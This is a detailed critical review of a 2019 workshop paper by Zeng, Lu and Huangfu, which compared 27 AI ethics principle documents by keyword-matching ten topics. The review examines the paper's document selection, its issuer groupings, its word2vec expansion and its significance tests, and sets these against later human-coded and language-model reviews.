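# "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2019)

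## The question the paper asked and the 27 documents it compared

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), by Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, is a short study comparing 27 published sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). All three worked at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. They checked which of ten topics, including privacy and fairness, each set mentions. They also launched an online platform of the same name (LAIP), where anyone can search and compare the texts.

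An AI principles document is a public list of the values or commitments that its issuer thinks should govern how people build and use AI. These lists are usually short and not legally binding. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 are typical. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published them as 23 numbered items, each with a heading and a sentence or so of text. The last item, headed "Common Good", is that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". The institute invited people to sign the principles, and at one count 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others had done so.

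Going by the years in the paper's citations, two of the 27 documents come from 2016, 13 from 2017 and 12 from 2018. The paper's only explanation for this surge is that the ethics and social impact of AI had drawn serious attention. A forum report, the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, also dates the start of the wave to 2017 and lists governments, think tanks and technology firms among the issuers. Some cases suggest more specific motives. KAIST, a South Korean university, issued a code of ethics for AI in 2018 in response to protests over its part in developing autonomous weapons, according to Heath (2020), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a summary of a study by the researcher Danit Gal. Google published its principles on 7 June 2018, according to the timeline in TechNode (2019), about two months after thousands of its employees had signed a letter against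 its work on a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. An organisation could also write a list of principles in weeks, without waiting for any legislature, and once its rivals had one, having none probably began to look like an omission.

### Authors, funding and publication

Zeng is a professor of brain-inspired intelligence, a branch of AI research modelled on the brain. He held a fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China Center from 2018 to 2020, and the institute's profile of him, *Yi Zeng*, describes his task for the fellowship year as "forming and analyzing the global landscape of AI Principles". The paper closely matches that task. Lu and Huangfu, both at the same institute, contributed equally to it. China's Ministry of Science and Technology funded the work through its research centre for "new generation" AI and a project on key issues of social ethics for AI.

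Zeng, Lu and Huangfu posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in December 2018 and presented it at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 alongside the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019) put the workshop's papers online a week before the meeting, in *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper among nine "Short Poster Papers" (*SafeAI@AAAI 2019*). In their call for papers, the organisers asked for short position papers of two to four pages and promised each submission two or three reviewers (EasyChair, *SafeAI 2019*).

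"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" is a workshop poster with light peer review, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a systematic review. The format left little room to describe the method, and several of the weaknesses below come from details that Zeng, Lu and Huangfu left out for lack of space, or perhaps inclination.

### The question and the selection rules

Zeng and colleagues asked what the many published sets of AI principles, which they call "principle proposals", have in common, what is unique to each, and whether any one of them could replace the rest. Zeng's research centre later restated the aim on its page about the platform, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), as finding out how far the proposals "share common values, differ and complete each other".

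Asking whether a proposal is "complete" presupposes that the proposals are parts of one larger whole, so that when one list lacks a topic and another has it, the second fills a gap in the first. But proposals can also contradict one another, and a count of shared topics will not reveal this. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" states in its abstract that no proposal covers everything the others cover, and that nobody should simply adopt one of them. How significant this finding is depends on how finely the subject is divided, since a long document may well look complete against a handful of broad headings but no document will against a few hundred detailed ones.

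The comparison includes only documents about the general governance of AI. These can be guidelines, codes or "initiatives" as well as texts with the word "principles" in the title. The authors write that such a document typically lists its points item by item, and that its issuer presents it as an expression of values and attitudes towards understanding, developing and using AI. They excluded traditional principles on robotics and detailed technical discussions, including technical standards.

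These rules are sensible, but they do not fully determine which documents belong on the list. IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which TechNode dates to September 2018, is missing, perhaps because IBM billed it as a practical guide for designers and developers. The list does include the Association for Computing Machinery's principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability, although they deal with only one aspect of the subject. Thilo Hagendorff used stricter criteria in an evaluation of 22 guidelines, which the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises. He required a document to treat AI ethics in general and to have either more than national scope or significant international influence, and he excluded company policies unless media coverage had made them well known. Zeng and colleagues set no threshold of reach or fame, so a press release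 from Sage, a British maker of accounting software, counts as one proposal, as do the principles of the IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu also don't say how they found the 27 proposals they had collected "to date", including where they looked, in which languages, or what they rejected. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin and colleagues, 2019), a larger survey of ethics guidelines, recorded each document's issuer, the issuer's country and type, the date, and how the document was found, including whether it was in the first 30 web search results. Its table also suggests what a systematic search would have added. The Finnish company Tieto published AI ethics guidelines on 17 October 2018, an international conference of data protection commissioners adopted a declaration on 23 October, and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica issued principles on 30 October.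 All three dates fall before the workshop's submission deadline of 5 November, but none of these documents is among the 27. Missing such recent texts is understandable, but the 27 are a collection that three people had to hand, so percentages of them shouldn't be taken as percentages of all the AI principles in the world.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu also selected text within each document. For most proposals they took only the titles of the principles, plus any comments from the original they thought necessary to make the titles self-explanatory. This makes a one-page list comparable with a long report, such as the book-length House of Lords committee report on AI in the United Kingdom, in which the code takes up only a few lines. But they give no rule for deciding which comments were necessary. Because their method looks for keywords, each extra sentence they included gave a topic another chance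 to be counted. An issuer's concern for privacy was sure to be counted if it appeared in a heading, but if it appeared only in the text underneath, it was counted only if they had copied that passage.

### How the authors sorted the documents

The paper divides the proposals by the background of the issuer into three issuer groups.

| Issuer group | Documents |
|---|---|
| Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations (13) | Asilomar AI Principles (Future of Life Institute, 2017); General Principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 (IEEE, 2017); Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (Association for Computing Machinery, 2017); Ethical Guidelines (Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2017); Montreal Declaration (University of Montreal, 2017); three ideas from the Human-Centered AI Initiative (Stanford, 2018); Three Rules for AI Systems (Oren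 Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI, 2017); Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (2018); Universal Guidelines for AI (The Public Voice, 2018); Principles for the Governance of AI (The Future Society, 2017); Tenets (Partnership on AI, 2016); Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI (UNI Global Union, 2017); AI Policy Principles (Information Technology Industry Council, 2017) |
| Governments (4) | AI R&D Principles (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2017); Draft AI Utilization Principles (same ministry, 2018); AI Code (UK House of Lords, 2018); Ethical principles and democratic prerequisites (European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018) |
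| Industry (10) | Ethics & Society Principles (DeepMind, 2017); Charter (OpenAI, 2018); Our Principles (Google, 2018); AI Principles (Microsoft, 2018); ten AI rules (Satya Nadella, Microsoft, 2016); Principles for the Cognitive Era (IBM, 2017); Principles for Trust and Transparency (IBM, 2018); Five Core Principles (Sage, 2017); Guiding Principles for AI (SAP, 2018); AI Ethics Guidelines (Sony, 2018) |

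The grouping matters because the authors go on to compare the three groups' average use of each topic, but the groups are less uniform than their labels suggest. Only two of the 13 documents in the academic and non-profit group, which the authors shorten to "academia" when they discuss their results, come from universities (Montreal and Stanford). Three more come from professional societies. The group also includes the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, according to TechNode. Three of those five companies also have documents in the industry group. The academic and non-profit group further includes the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body that represents technology companies in Washington, and UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions whose members may well face ITI's members in negotiations.

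All of these are legally non-profits. Sorting the documents by whose interests they represent, however, would move the Partnership and ITI to industry and change the split from 13, 4 and 10 to 11, 4 and 12. The authors did not always sort by legal form either. They placed OpenAI's charter under industry, with a footnote that OpenAI identifies itself as "a non-profit AI research company", and the rules of Oren Etzioni, then head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, under academia.

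A different difficulty is that Etzioni's rules come from a newspaper opinion piece and Nadella's ten from a magazine article. Each is one executive's view but counts as much as an organisation's official position. Nadella's article also gives Microsoft two entries in the industry group, as many as IBM. The ten industry documents therefore represent eight organisations, or seven companies if one counts DeepMind with Google, whose parent company owned it.

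The government group is the weakest of the three, because only two of its four documents come from a government ministry. Both are from Japan's communications ministry, and one is a draft. The other two come from a House of Lords committee, which is part of the legislature and does not speak for the British government, and the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. (Jobin and colleagues put a later EU expert group in a separate class for intergovernmental and supranational bodies.) Each document accounts for a quarter of any "government" average, so Japan's communications ministry accounts for half.

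No document in the group comes from the government of the United States or of China, the two countries that lead in AI. The absence of any American public body is conspicuous because American organisations wrote most of the documents in the other two groups. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" does not comment on it. China had no government-backed principles to collect in 2018. Danit Gal, in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes three sets, and the earliest, the Beijing AI Principles that Zeng helped to draft, dates from May 2019. The group also omits the ethics guidelines that South Korea's National Information Society Agency issued in April 2018, which Heath records and which appear to have qualified.

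### Who wrote the Harmonious AI Principles

One Chinese proposal is on the list, among the academic and non-profit documents: the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP) of 2018. Zeng wrote them, although the paper's reference list credits a "HAIP Initiative" and names no person. His research centre's list of the norms that its scientists led or helped to write, *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, includes HAIP with the note "Yi Zeng as the author". The principles' web address is also within the domain of the Institute of Automation, where the paper's three authors all worked, in the part that hosts Zeng's brain-inspired AI project.

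Zeng, the lead author, had thus written one of the documents compared, and the paper does not disclose this, though one sentence would have been enough. The effect on the figures is probably small, since HAIP is one text of 27, and anyone who followed the address could have guessed where it came from. But the authors chose the keywords and decided how much of each document to extract by hand, and both choices affected a text that one of them had written.

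HAIP also takes an unusual position. In Heath's summary, it seeks harmony between humans and AI through mutual respect, empathy and altruism, and its ideas include privacy for AI systems and an end to human bias against machines. In a later set of slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng treats "Harmonious AI" as a separate school of thought from the "human-centered" AI of Stanford and Japan and the "trustworthy" AI of the European Union, and traces it to Confucian ideas of harmony. The 2018 paper closes by urging people who write future principles to move from human-centred to "harmonious" design, which is the outlook of HAIP, the only one of the 27 proposals that Zeng wrote himself.

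## How the paper matched texts to topics

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* compares 27 texts that use different headings and vocabularies. To find which texts dealt with the same subjects, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu chose ten topics and wrote a list of keywords for each. They expanded the lists with the help of word2vec, a language-processing method, then searched each text for the keywords and recorded which topics they matched.

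### Ten topics and 57 keywords

The authors picked the starting keywords by hand. The table shortens the two longest lists.

| Topic | Keywords | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | humanity, beneficial, well-being, human right, dignity, freedom, education, common good and others | 11 |
| Collaboration | collaboration, partnership, cooperation, dialogue | 4 |
| Share | share, equal, equity, inequity, inequality | 5 |
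| Fairness | fairness, justice, bias, discrimination, prejudice | 5 |
| Transparency | transparency, explainable, predictable, intelligible, audit, trace, opaque | 7 |
| Privacy | privacy, personal information, data protection, informed, explicit confirmation, control the data, notice and consent | 7 |
| Security | security, cybersecurity, cyberattack, hacks, confidential | 5 |
| Safety | safety, validation, verification, test, controllability, human control and others | 8 |
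| Accountability | accountability, responsibility | 2 |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence | 3 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and ASI for artificial superintelligence. The paper does not define the other topics, so in practice each one covers whatever its keywords match. "Share", for instance, seems to be about spreading the benefits of AI widely. But "equal" is one of its keywords, so a promise of equal treatment counts towards "share", though most readers would probably file it under fairness.

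The lists also differ in length. The one for "humanity" has 11 terms and the one for "accountability" has two, which biases any comparison between topics toward those with longer lists. Phrases as specific as "explicit confirmation" and "control the data" seem to come from the documents themselves. If so, the lists suit these 27 texts better than they would suit a new one.

### Adding similar words

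A search for "collaboration" alone would miss a text in which a company promises to "collaborate". To catch such variants, Zeng and colleagues used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, produces these vectors by training a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours in a large body of text. Words that tend to appear in similar surroundings, such as "doctor" and "physician", end up with similar numbers. Zeng and colleagues used a ready-made set of vectors that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each word.

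The usual measure of closeness between two vectors, and the one the authors used, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction.

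In an invented example with only two numbers per word, suppose "fairness" is (3, 4), "fair" is (4, 3) and "tractor" is (4, −3). Each vector has a length of 5. The dot product of "fairness" and "fair" is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The dot product of "fairness" and "tractor" is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so their similarity is zero.

For each keyword, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu ranked other words by this measure, from most to least similar. They read down the list to the first word whose meaning had "obviously deviated" from the keyword's and dropped every word with a lower similarity. They then added some phrases with similar meanings.

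The cut-off therefore depends on someone's judgement, and the paper does not report who made it or whether a second person checked it. The cut-off also makes the result depend on the order of the list, so if an odd word ranks fifth and a perfect synonym sixth, the synonym is lost. The paper also gives no rule for a word that is close to the keywords of two topics.

News articles are also an awkward source for this purpose, because "share" in a newspaper very often means a share in a company. The words nearest to it therefore probably include many stock-market terms. A sensible reader would cut the list where those terms begin, perhaps at the very top, and gain little from it. Words that appear in similar contexts also don't always have similar meanings, since opposites such as "rise" and "fall" appear in much the same sentences.

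"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" gives only two examples of expanded lists, so it is hard to know how much the vectors contributed. "Collaboration" gained "collaborations", "collaborative", "collaboratively", "collaborate", "collaborates" and "collaborating". "Fairness" gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". All ten additions share a root with their keyword, and a simple program that strips prefixes and suffixes would have found them without any vectors. The examples don't show whether the method also found words with the same meaning but a different root, such as "impartial" for "fair", which would be a better test of the vectors.

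With the expanded lists in hand, the authors calculated each proposal's topic coverage, the share of the ten topics that it mentions:

topic coverage = number of topics mentioned / 10

A topic counts as mentioned if any of its terms appears even once, so a passing reference to privacy counts as much as a chapter on it. The paper's charts use colour to show how often the terms appeared, but this does not affect coverage.

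### An example: Etzioni's three rules

Oren Etzioni's three rules for AI, one of the shortest proposals, show how the matching can go wrong. The *New York Times* published them in an opinion article in September 2017, and The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints the article in full. Under the rules, an AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, it "must clearly disclose that it is not human", and it "cannot retain or disclose confidential information without explicit approval" from the source.

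The results below come from searching this article for the 57 hand-chosen keywords. They are an illustration, not the paper's own score, because Zeng and colleagues also used expanded lists and decided for themselves how much of the article to include.

| Text searched | Keywords found | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The three rules | confidential (security) | 10% |
| The rules and Etzioni's comments on them | the above, plus dialogue (collaboration) | 20% |
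| The whole article | the above, plus humanity, privacy and safety (one topic each) | 50% |

Etzioni's rule on confidential information is about privacy. His examples are a smart speaker that overhears conversations at home and a talking doll that a child might confide in. But "confidential" is a security keyword, so the rule was matched to security. It was not matched to privacy, because the privacy keywords include "personal information" and "explicit confirmation", while Etzioni wrote "confidential information" and "explicit approval".

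The other two rules match no topic. The rule about obeying the law concerns accountability but contains neither of that topic's two keywords. The rule that a machine must identify itself belongs under transparency, but "disclose" is not on the keyword list. The expansion may well have added it.

Etzioni, who wrote the rules, interpreted them the same way. In February 2018 he presented the same ideas to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as "responsibility", "full disclosure" and the protection of privacy (*Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, 2018). If he had used the word "responsibility" in the rules, they would have scored for accountability. Instead, the keywords matched the rules to only one topic, which was wrong, and missed all three he had in mind.

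Adding more of the article raises the score, but partly through misleading matches. "Dialogue" comes from a remark about chatbots that hold "increasingly sophisticated dialogue with real people", which has nothing to do with collaboration between researchers or countries. "Humanity" comes from Elon Musk's warning of an "existential threat to humanity", which Etzioni mentions but calls alarmist. The matches for privacy and safety are fairer, since he lists both as real concerns. The score for the same author's views ranges from 10% to 50%, depending on how much of the page one copies.

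### Did the expansion make the analysis more accurate?

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu report in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* that the longer word lists "significantly increased topics found in principles", and that this made the analysis "more accurate and robust" against differences in wording. The increase alone does not show that the analysis became more accurate, because adding words to a list can never reduce the number of topics found, and even random words would have increased it.

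Accuracy here means both recall, the share of the real mentions that a search finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are real. Expansion probably improved recall, since a proposal containing a promise to "collaborate" is about collaboration, but its effect on precision is unknown. Measuring either would have required people to read the texts and decide which topics each one covered, as people did for later reviews of AI principles. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" reports no such check. It would have been a fairly small job, since 27 proposals and ten topics make 270 yes-or-no decisions, and the extracted texts were mostly headings.

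Zeng, Lu and Huangfu acknowledge that words are ambiguous. "Race" in the Asilomar principles refers to an arms race, which they treat as a matter of collaboration, while in UNI Global Union's principles it appears beside gender and sexual orientation and belongs under fairness. The Asilomar principles call for great caution about "self-improvement" by AI systems, whereas the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks its own members to improve themselves. Word2vec can't distinguish these meanings because it gives each spelling a single vector.

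Several of the 57 keywords have the same problem, although these two words are not among them. "Informed" counts towards privacy, presumably because of informed consent, but it would also match a promise to keep the public informed about AI. "Test" counts towards safety whatever is being tested.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu also describe a subtler difficulty with "Transparency": people may want to see how a system reached a decision either to check that it was fair or to find out why it failed and make it safer. The Asilomar principles have separate items for these purposes, "Judicial Transparency" and "Failure Transparency", but the researchers found that most other proposals cover only one of them or mix the two. They see this as a sign of real links between the topics, which seems right. However, their count records only that the word "transparency" appears, and it includes fairness or safety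 only if a keyword from those lists appears too.

A keyword search also counts a word whether the text is for or against the idea. The paper quotes the IEEE's recommendation that AI systems should not have "rights and privileges equal to human rights". Under the printed keyword lists, "equal" would count towards "share" and "human rights" towards "humanity". But the recommendation is about keeping machines subordinate to people, not about how people should share the benefits of AI.

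The method is least reliable for short texts in ordinary prose, like Etzioni's, where a single word decides whether a topic counts. It works better on the headings of principles, which use a few conventional words, and a heading that reads "Privacy" or "Fairness" is rarely about anything else. In a long proposal, a topic can also be matched in several places, so one missed word seldom changes the result. It's reasonable to use the coverage scores as a rough guide to which subjects the longer documents raise, but not to read much into a difference of one or two topics.

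### How the platform stores and searches the links

The LAIP platform stores the links between principles in RDF and OWL, two standard formats for publishing data on the web. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, breaks information into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Failure Transparency – mentions – transparency". OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds definitions of categories and how they relate, which might specify, for example, that every keyword belongs to a topic. A program can use these definitions to infer links that nobody entered by hand. Data in these formats is also fairly easy to combine with other collections. The paper does not describe the categories and relations that LAIP uses.

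Users can search by keyword, or start from a paragraph and get a list of principles with similar meaning. The research centre's page about the platform, also called *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, adds that they can compare proposals by keyword, topic or paragraph. A crude match does little harm here because users can read the text themselves. Someone who searches for "confidential" and finds Etzioni's rule under security can read it and see that it is about privacy. A reader who sees only a percentage in a chart can't check the match this way.

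### Language models as an alternative

Researchers now generally sort large numbers of policy documents with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which process whole passages and not only single words. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* on more than 950 laws, standards and other documents about AI.

Their project has since grown, and its scoring rules address two of the faults described above. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that the model gives a document one of three scores for each of 24 risks: no mention, a brief mention, or good coverage, which typically takes at least a paragraph on specific measures. The document also has to discuss the risk itself, so describing how an agency will oversee AI counts as covering "governance failure"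 only if the text explains how that oversight might fail.

The model did not always follow this distinction. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for the result to be usable, though this was among the risks it found most often. A keyword search makes much the same mistake in a simpler form. Before choosing a model, the team had compared models with human reviewers on only six documents, and the initiative's *AI Governance* says a systematic validation study was still under way.

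The best figures for agreement with human coders come from a study of company documents. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, a language model first decided whether a passage acknowledged any risk from AI and then said which. The researchers measured agreement on the initial yes-or-no decision with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement one would expect by chance:

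κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond what luck would produce. If two coders agree on 90% of passages but would have agreed on 80% by luck, kappa is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual human coders, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between one human coder and another, so the model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. The model was also instructed to ignore passages that merely report an outsider's position, which would have excluded Etzioni's mention of Musk. When human reviewers checked the harder question of which risk a passage concerned, they could see the model's answer and the evidence it had quoted, so their check was less independent.

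Comparing whole documents, which is closer to what Zeng and colleagues attempted, has worked less well. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models rate the similarity of pairs of AI safety documents from 0 to 5 under 15 headings. On the two pairs that three human experts also rated, the models' scores differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, while the experts' scores were mostly close to one another. Scores also varied substantially between models. All five were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and stronger ones might do better.

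High agreement can also overstate a model's ability when the test is easy. In *Topic Discovery and Classification for Responsible Generative AI Adaptation in Higher Education* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted universities' policy statements with a precision of 0.92 to 0.97 and a recall of 0.85 to 0.97. But the researchers tested it only on 72 statements that the experts had all agreed about. For one category, the use of AI in learning, the right answer was "not mentioned" for 70 of the 72.

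Human coders are also an imperfect standard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models. They found that recent models agreed with attentive people about as often as people agreed with one another. Models tended to disagree on the same texts that people disagreed on, and clearer written instructions increased agreement among both models and people. A human check of the 2018 paper would therefore have needed a definition of each topic as well as a list of words, so that two readers could settle whether a rule about confidential information belongs under privacy, security or both.

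## What the comparison found, and how later studies compare

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu ranked the 27 proposals by how many of the ten topics each one mentioned and, separately, by how many of the keywords it contained. They also compared how often the three issuer groups mentioned each topic. The rankings suggest that many proposals mention most of the ten topics. The evidence for differences between the groups is much weaker, and the largest later study of the question found a different set of differences.

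### Which proposals covered the most topics

Zeng and colleagues write that "one of the principle proposals covered all the major topics", but don't name it in the text. "One" may be a slip for "none", which would better suit their argument that no proposal is complete. Their research centre's page about the platform, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, says that none can be "perfect and complete for every scenario". But "one" also makes sense, because a proposal can mention all ten topics and still lack much of what the others contain.

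If there was such a proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are a good candidate. They contain words for all ten topics, if related forms such as "secure" for security count. The only match for fairness is in a question listed under research funding, about how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient", which has little to do with biased algorithms. A perfect score would therefore depend on whether Zeng, Lu and Huangfu copied that question as well as the heading above it.

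The Harmonious AI Principles (HAIP), which Zeng wrote, covered eight of the ten topics and came joint seventh. The guidelines of the German software company SAP came joint 14th and apparently covered seven, omitting share, accountability and AGI/ASI. If tied proposals share the best available place, six proposals must have covered nine or ten topics and seven must have covered exactly eight. So 13 of the 27 proposals, nearly half, covered at least eight topics, though a single word can be enough for a topic to count as covered.

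The keyword ranking reverses the order of these two, with SAP 10th and HAIP 16th. Zeng and colleagues explain that SAP discussed collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety extensively, whereas HAIP covered more topics in less detail. That is plausible, but the number of different keywords in a text measures the variety of its vocabulary as much as its depth. A single sentence containing "privacy", "personal information" and "data protection" matches more keywords than three pages on privacy that use only the first term.

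Eight of the top ten proposals by keywords were also in the top ten by topics. This agreement provides little extra information because every keyword belongs to a topic and the two scores tend to rise together.

The rankings also exaggerate small differences. HAIP and SAP are seven places apart on topics but differ by only one topic, and they would probably have tied if SAP's guidelines had included the word "accountable". Zeng, Lu and Huangfu caution that low coverage may only mean that an issuer chose a different emphasis. For instance, a company that sells business software can leave out superintelligence without neglecting anything its customers need to know.

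### How the three groups differed

Companies mentioned collaboration more, and security and privacy less. Governments mentioned security more and accountability less. In its text, "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" describes only one difference as significant, the one in accountability between governments and the academic and non-profit group.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu also guess at the companies' motives. They suggest that companies may like to mention collaboration because they can benefit from it but may have a less collaborative atmosphere than academia. They also suggest that "maybe" companies prefer to avoid privacy and security because these are sensitive issues for them. Word counts can't test these guesses. A company might equally say little about privacy because it has a separate privacy policy, or because its list of principles is short.

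The count for collaboration may not measure working atmosphere, which is what the guess is about. "Partnership" is one of the four collaboration keywords, and the industry group includes "The Partnership of the Future", an article by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about partnership between humans and machines. A company that mentions its membership of the Partnership on AI would also score for collaboration.

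To decide which differences were significant, the authors used t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of its uncertainty. In one common version,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is a group's average, s is the spread of values within the group and n is the number of documents. The larger t is, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike. Zeng and colleagues marked differences with a p-value below 0.05.

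Most of the uncertainty comes from the government group, which has only four documents. If the spread is the same in both groups, the government term is s²/4 and the academic term is s²/13, so the government term makes up about three quarters of the total under the square root. Four documents also give a poor estimate of the spread. If all four happened to use "accountability" and "responsibility" rarely, the spread would look tiny and the gap would look more certain than it is. Two of the four come from the same Japanese ministry, so they aren't really independent. A public body may well also discuss the subject in terms of "liability", which is not one of the two hand-chosen keywords.

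Ten topics and three pairs of groups allow 30 such tests. Even if no real differences existed, 30 tests at the 0.05 level would produce 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false positives on average, so a single significant result on accountability is about what chance would produce. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. They aren't quite independent, since each group appears in two of the three pairs, so 79% is a rough estimate. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.0017. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu mention no correction, and they don't report the exact p-values a reader would need to apply one.

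Zeng, Lu and Huangfu also don't mention adjusting for length, although a longer text has more room for every keyword. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, recorded the length of each document he compared. He gives figures for eight issuers' principles that are also among the 27, though he used slightly later versions of some.

| Document | Issuer group in the 2018 paper | Words |
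|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Principles | Industry | 75 |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society Principles | Industry | 417 |
| OpenAI Charter | Industry | 441 |
| Asilomar AI Principles | Academic and non-profit | 646 |
| Google's principles | Industry | 882 |
| Partnership on AI's tenets | Academic and non-profit | 1,481 |
| Information Technology Industry Council's principles | Academic and non-profit | 2,272 |
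| Montreal Declaration | Academic and non-profit | 4,754 |

The four industry texts average 454 words and the four others 2,288, about five times as many. If every issuer used one privacy keyword per 450 words, the industry texts would average one mention and the others five, even if all the issuers cared equally about privacy. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" relied mostly on headings, which would have narrowed the gap, but the Asilomar principles still have 23 headings, while Microsoft's whole text is 75 words long. Length could therefore explain why companies seemed to say less about privacy and security, but not why they mentioned collaboration more. This makes the collaboration finding somewhat more reliable than the other two, if the matches were good.

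### What larger reviews found

In four later reviews, people read the documents and decided which subjects each one covered. Hagendorff's review is the smallest. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, covers 84 documents. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, by Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), compares 112 documents by type of issuer, and *Worldwide AI Ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), covers 200.

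| Review | Documents | Headings | How the researchers assigned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* | 27 | 10 topics | Keyword search |
| *Artificial Intelligence* | 84 | 11 principles | People coded the texts and grouped the codes |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 issues | One researcher; a passing mention counted only in very brief guidelines |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 | 25 topics | Two people per document scored each topic as absent, minor or substantive |
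| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles | Ten people shared out the texts, then one reviewed all 200 |

The claim that no proposal is complete holds up well when topics are divided more finely. The longest document Hagendorff examined, the 2019 edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, has 108,092 words but covers only 18 of his 22 issues. The documents in Schiff and colleagues' collection cover 15.2 of 25 topics on average. Jobin and colleagues found that none of their 11 principles appears in all 84 documents, though a few documents might still contain all 11. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

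Broad headings produce more agreement. A review by Jessica Fjeld and others, as summarised by Corrêa and colleagues, sorted 36 documents under eight broad themes and found one of them, fairness and non-discrimination, in every document. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, finds deep agreement across cultures in LAIP's own collection, which by then had grown to more than 100 frameworks. But Younas relied on an interpretive reading of the platform's keyword categories, not on counts. Those categories are meant to group different texts under common headings, so they were bound to suggest common ground.

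Jobin and colleagues also found that documents that share a principle often differ on what it requires. Some recommend larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others recommend giving individuals more control over their data, and it is hard to do both. Listing both recommendations doesn't settle which should take priority.

Schiff and colleagues provide the closest test of the differences between issuers. They compared 54 documents from the public sector, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), including universities. Pairs of coders spent more than 40 hours reconciling their scores. The coders judged each topic relative to the document's length, so a one-sentence principle in a one-page code could count as substantive. The main results barely changed when a few ambiguous organisations were moved to another sector.

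A later study confirmed that sectors differ, but mostly in other ways. Private-sector documents covered 12 of the 25 topics on average, against 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for the public sector. Companies covered fewer topics in general rather than avoiding privacy in particular, which was among the five most prominent topics overall and an area of consensus across all three sectors. Document length could explain the narrower coverage here too, since the private documents averaged 14 pages and the others about 40 or more. Companies treated the topics they did cover in roughly as much depth as the other sectors did.

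The public sector stood out most clearly for its attention to unemployment and economic growth. Neither is among the ten topics of the 2018 paper, so Zeng and colleagues could not have found this difference. Schiff and colleagues report that NGOs stressed accountability more than companies did, but they do not single out a gap between NGOs and governments, the gap that Zeng and colleagues called significant.

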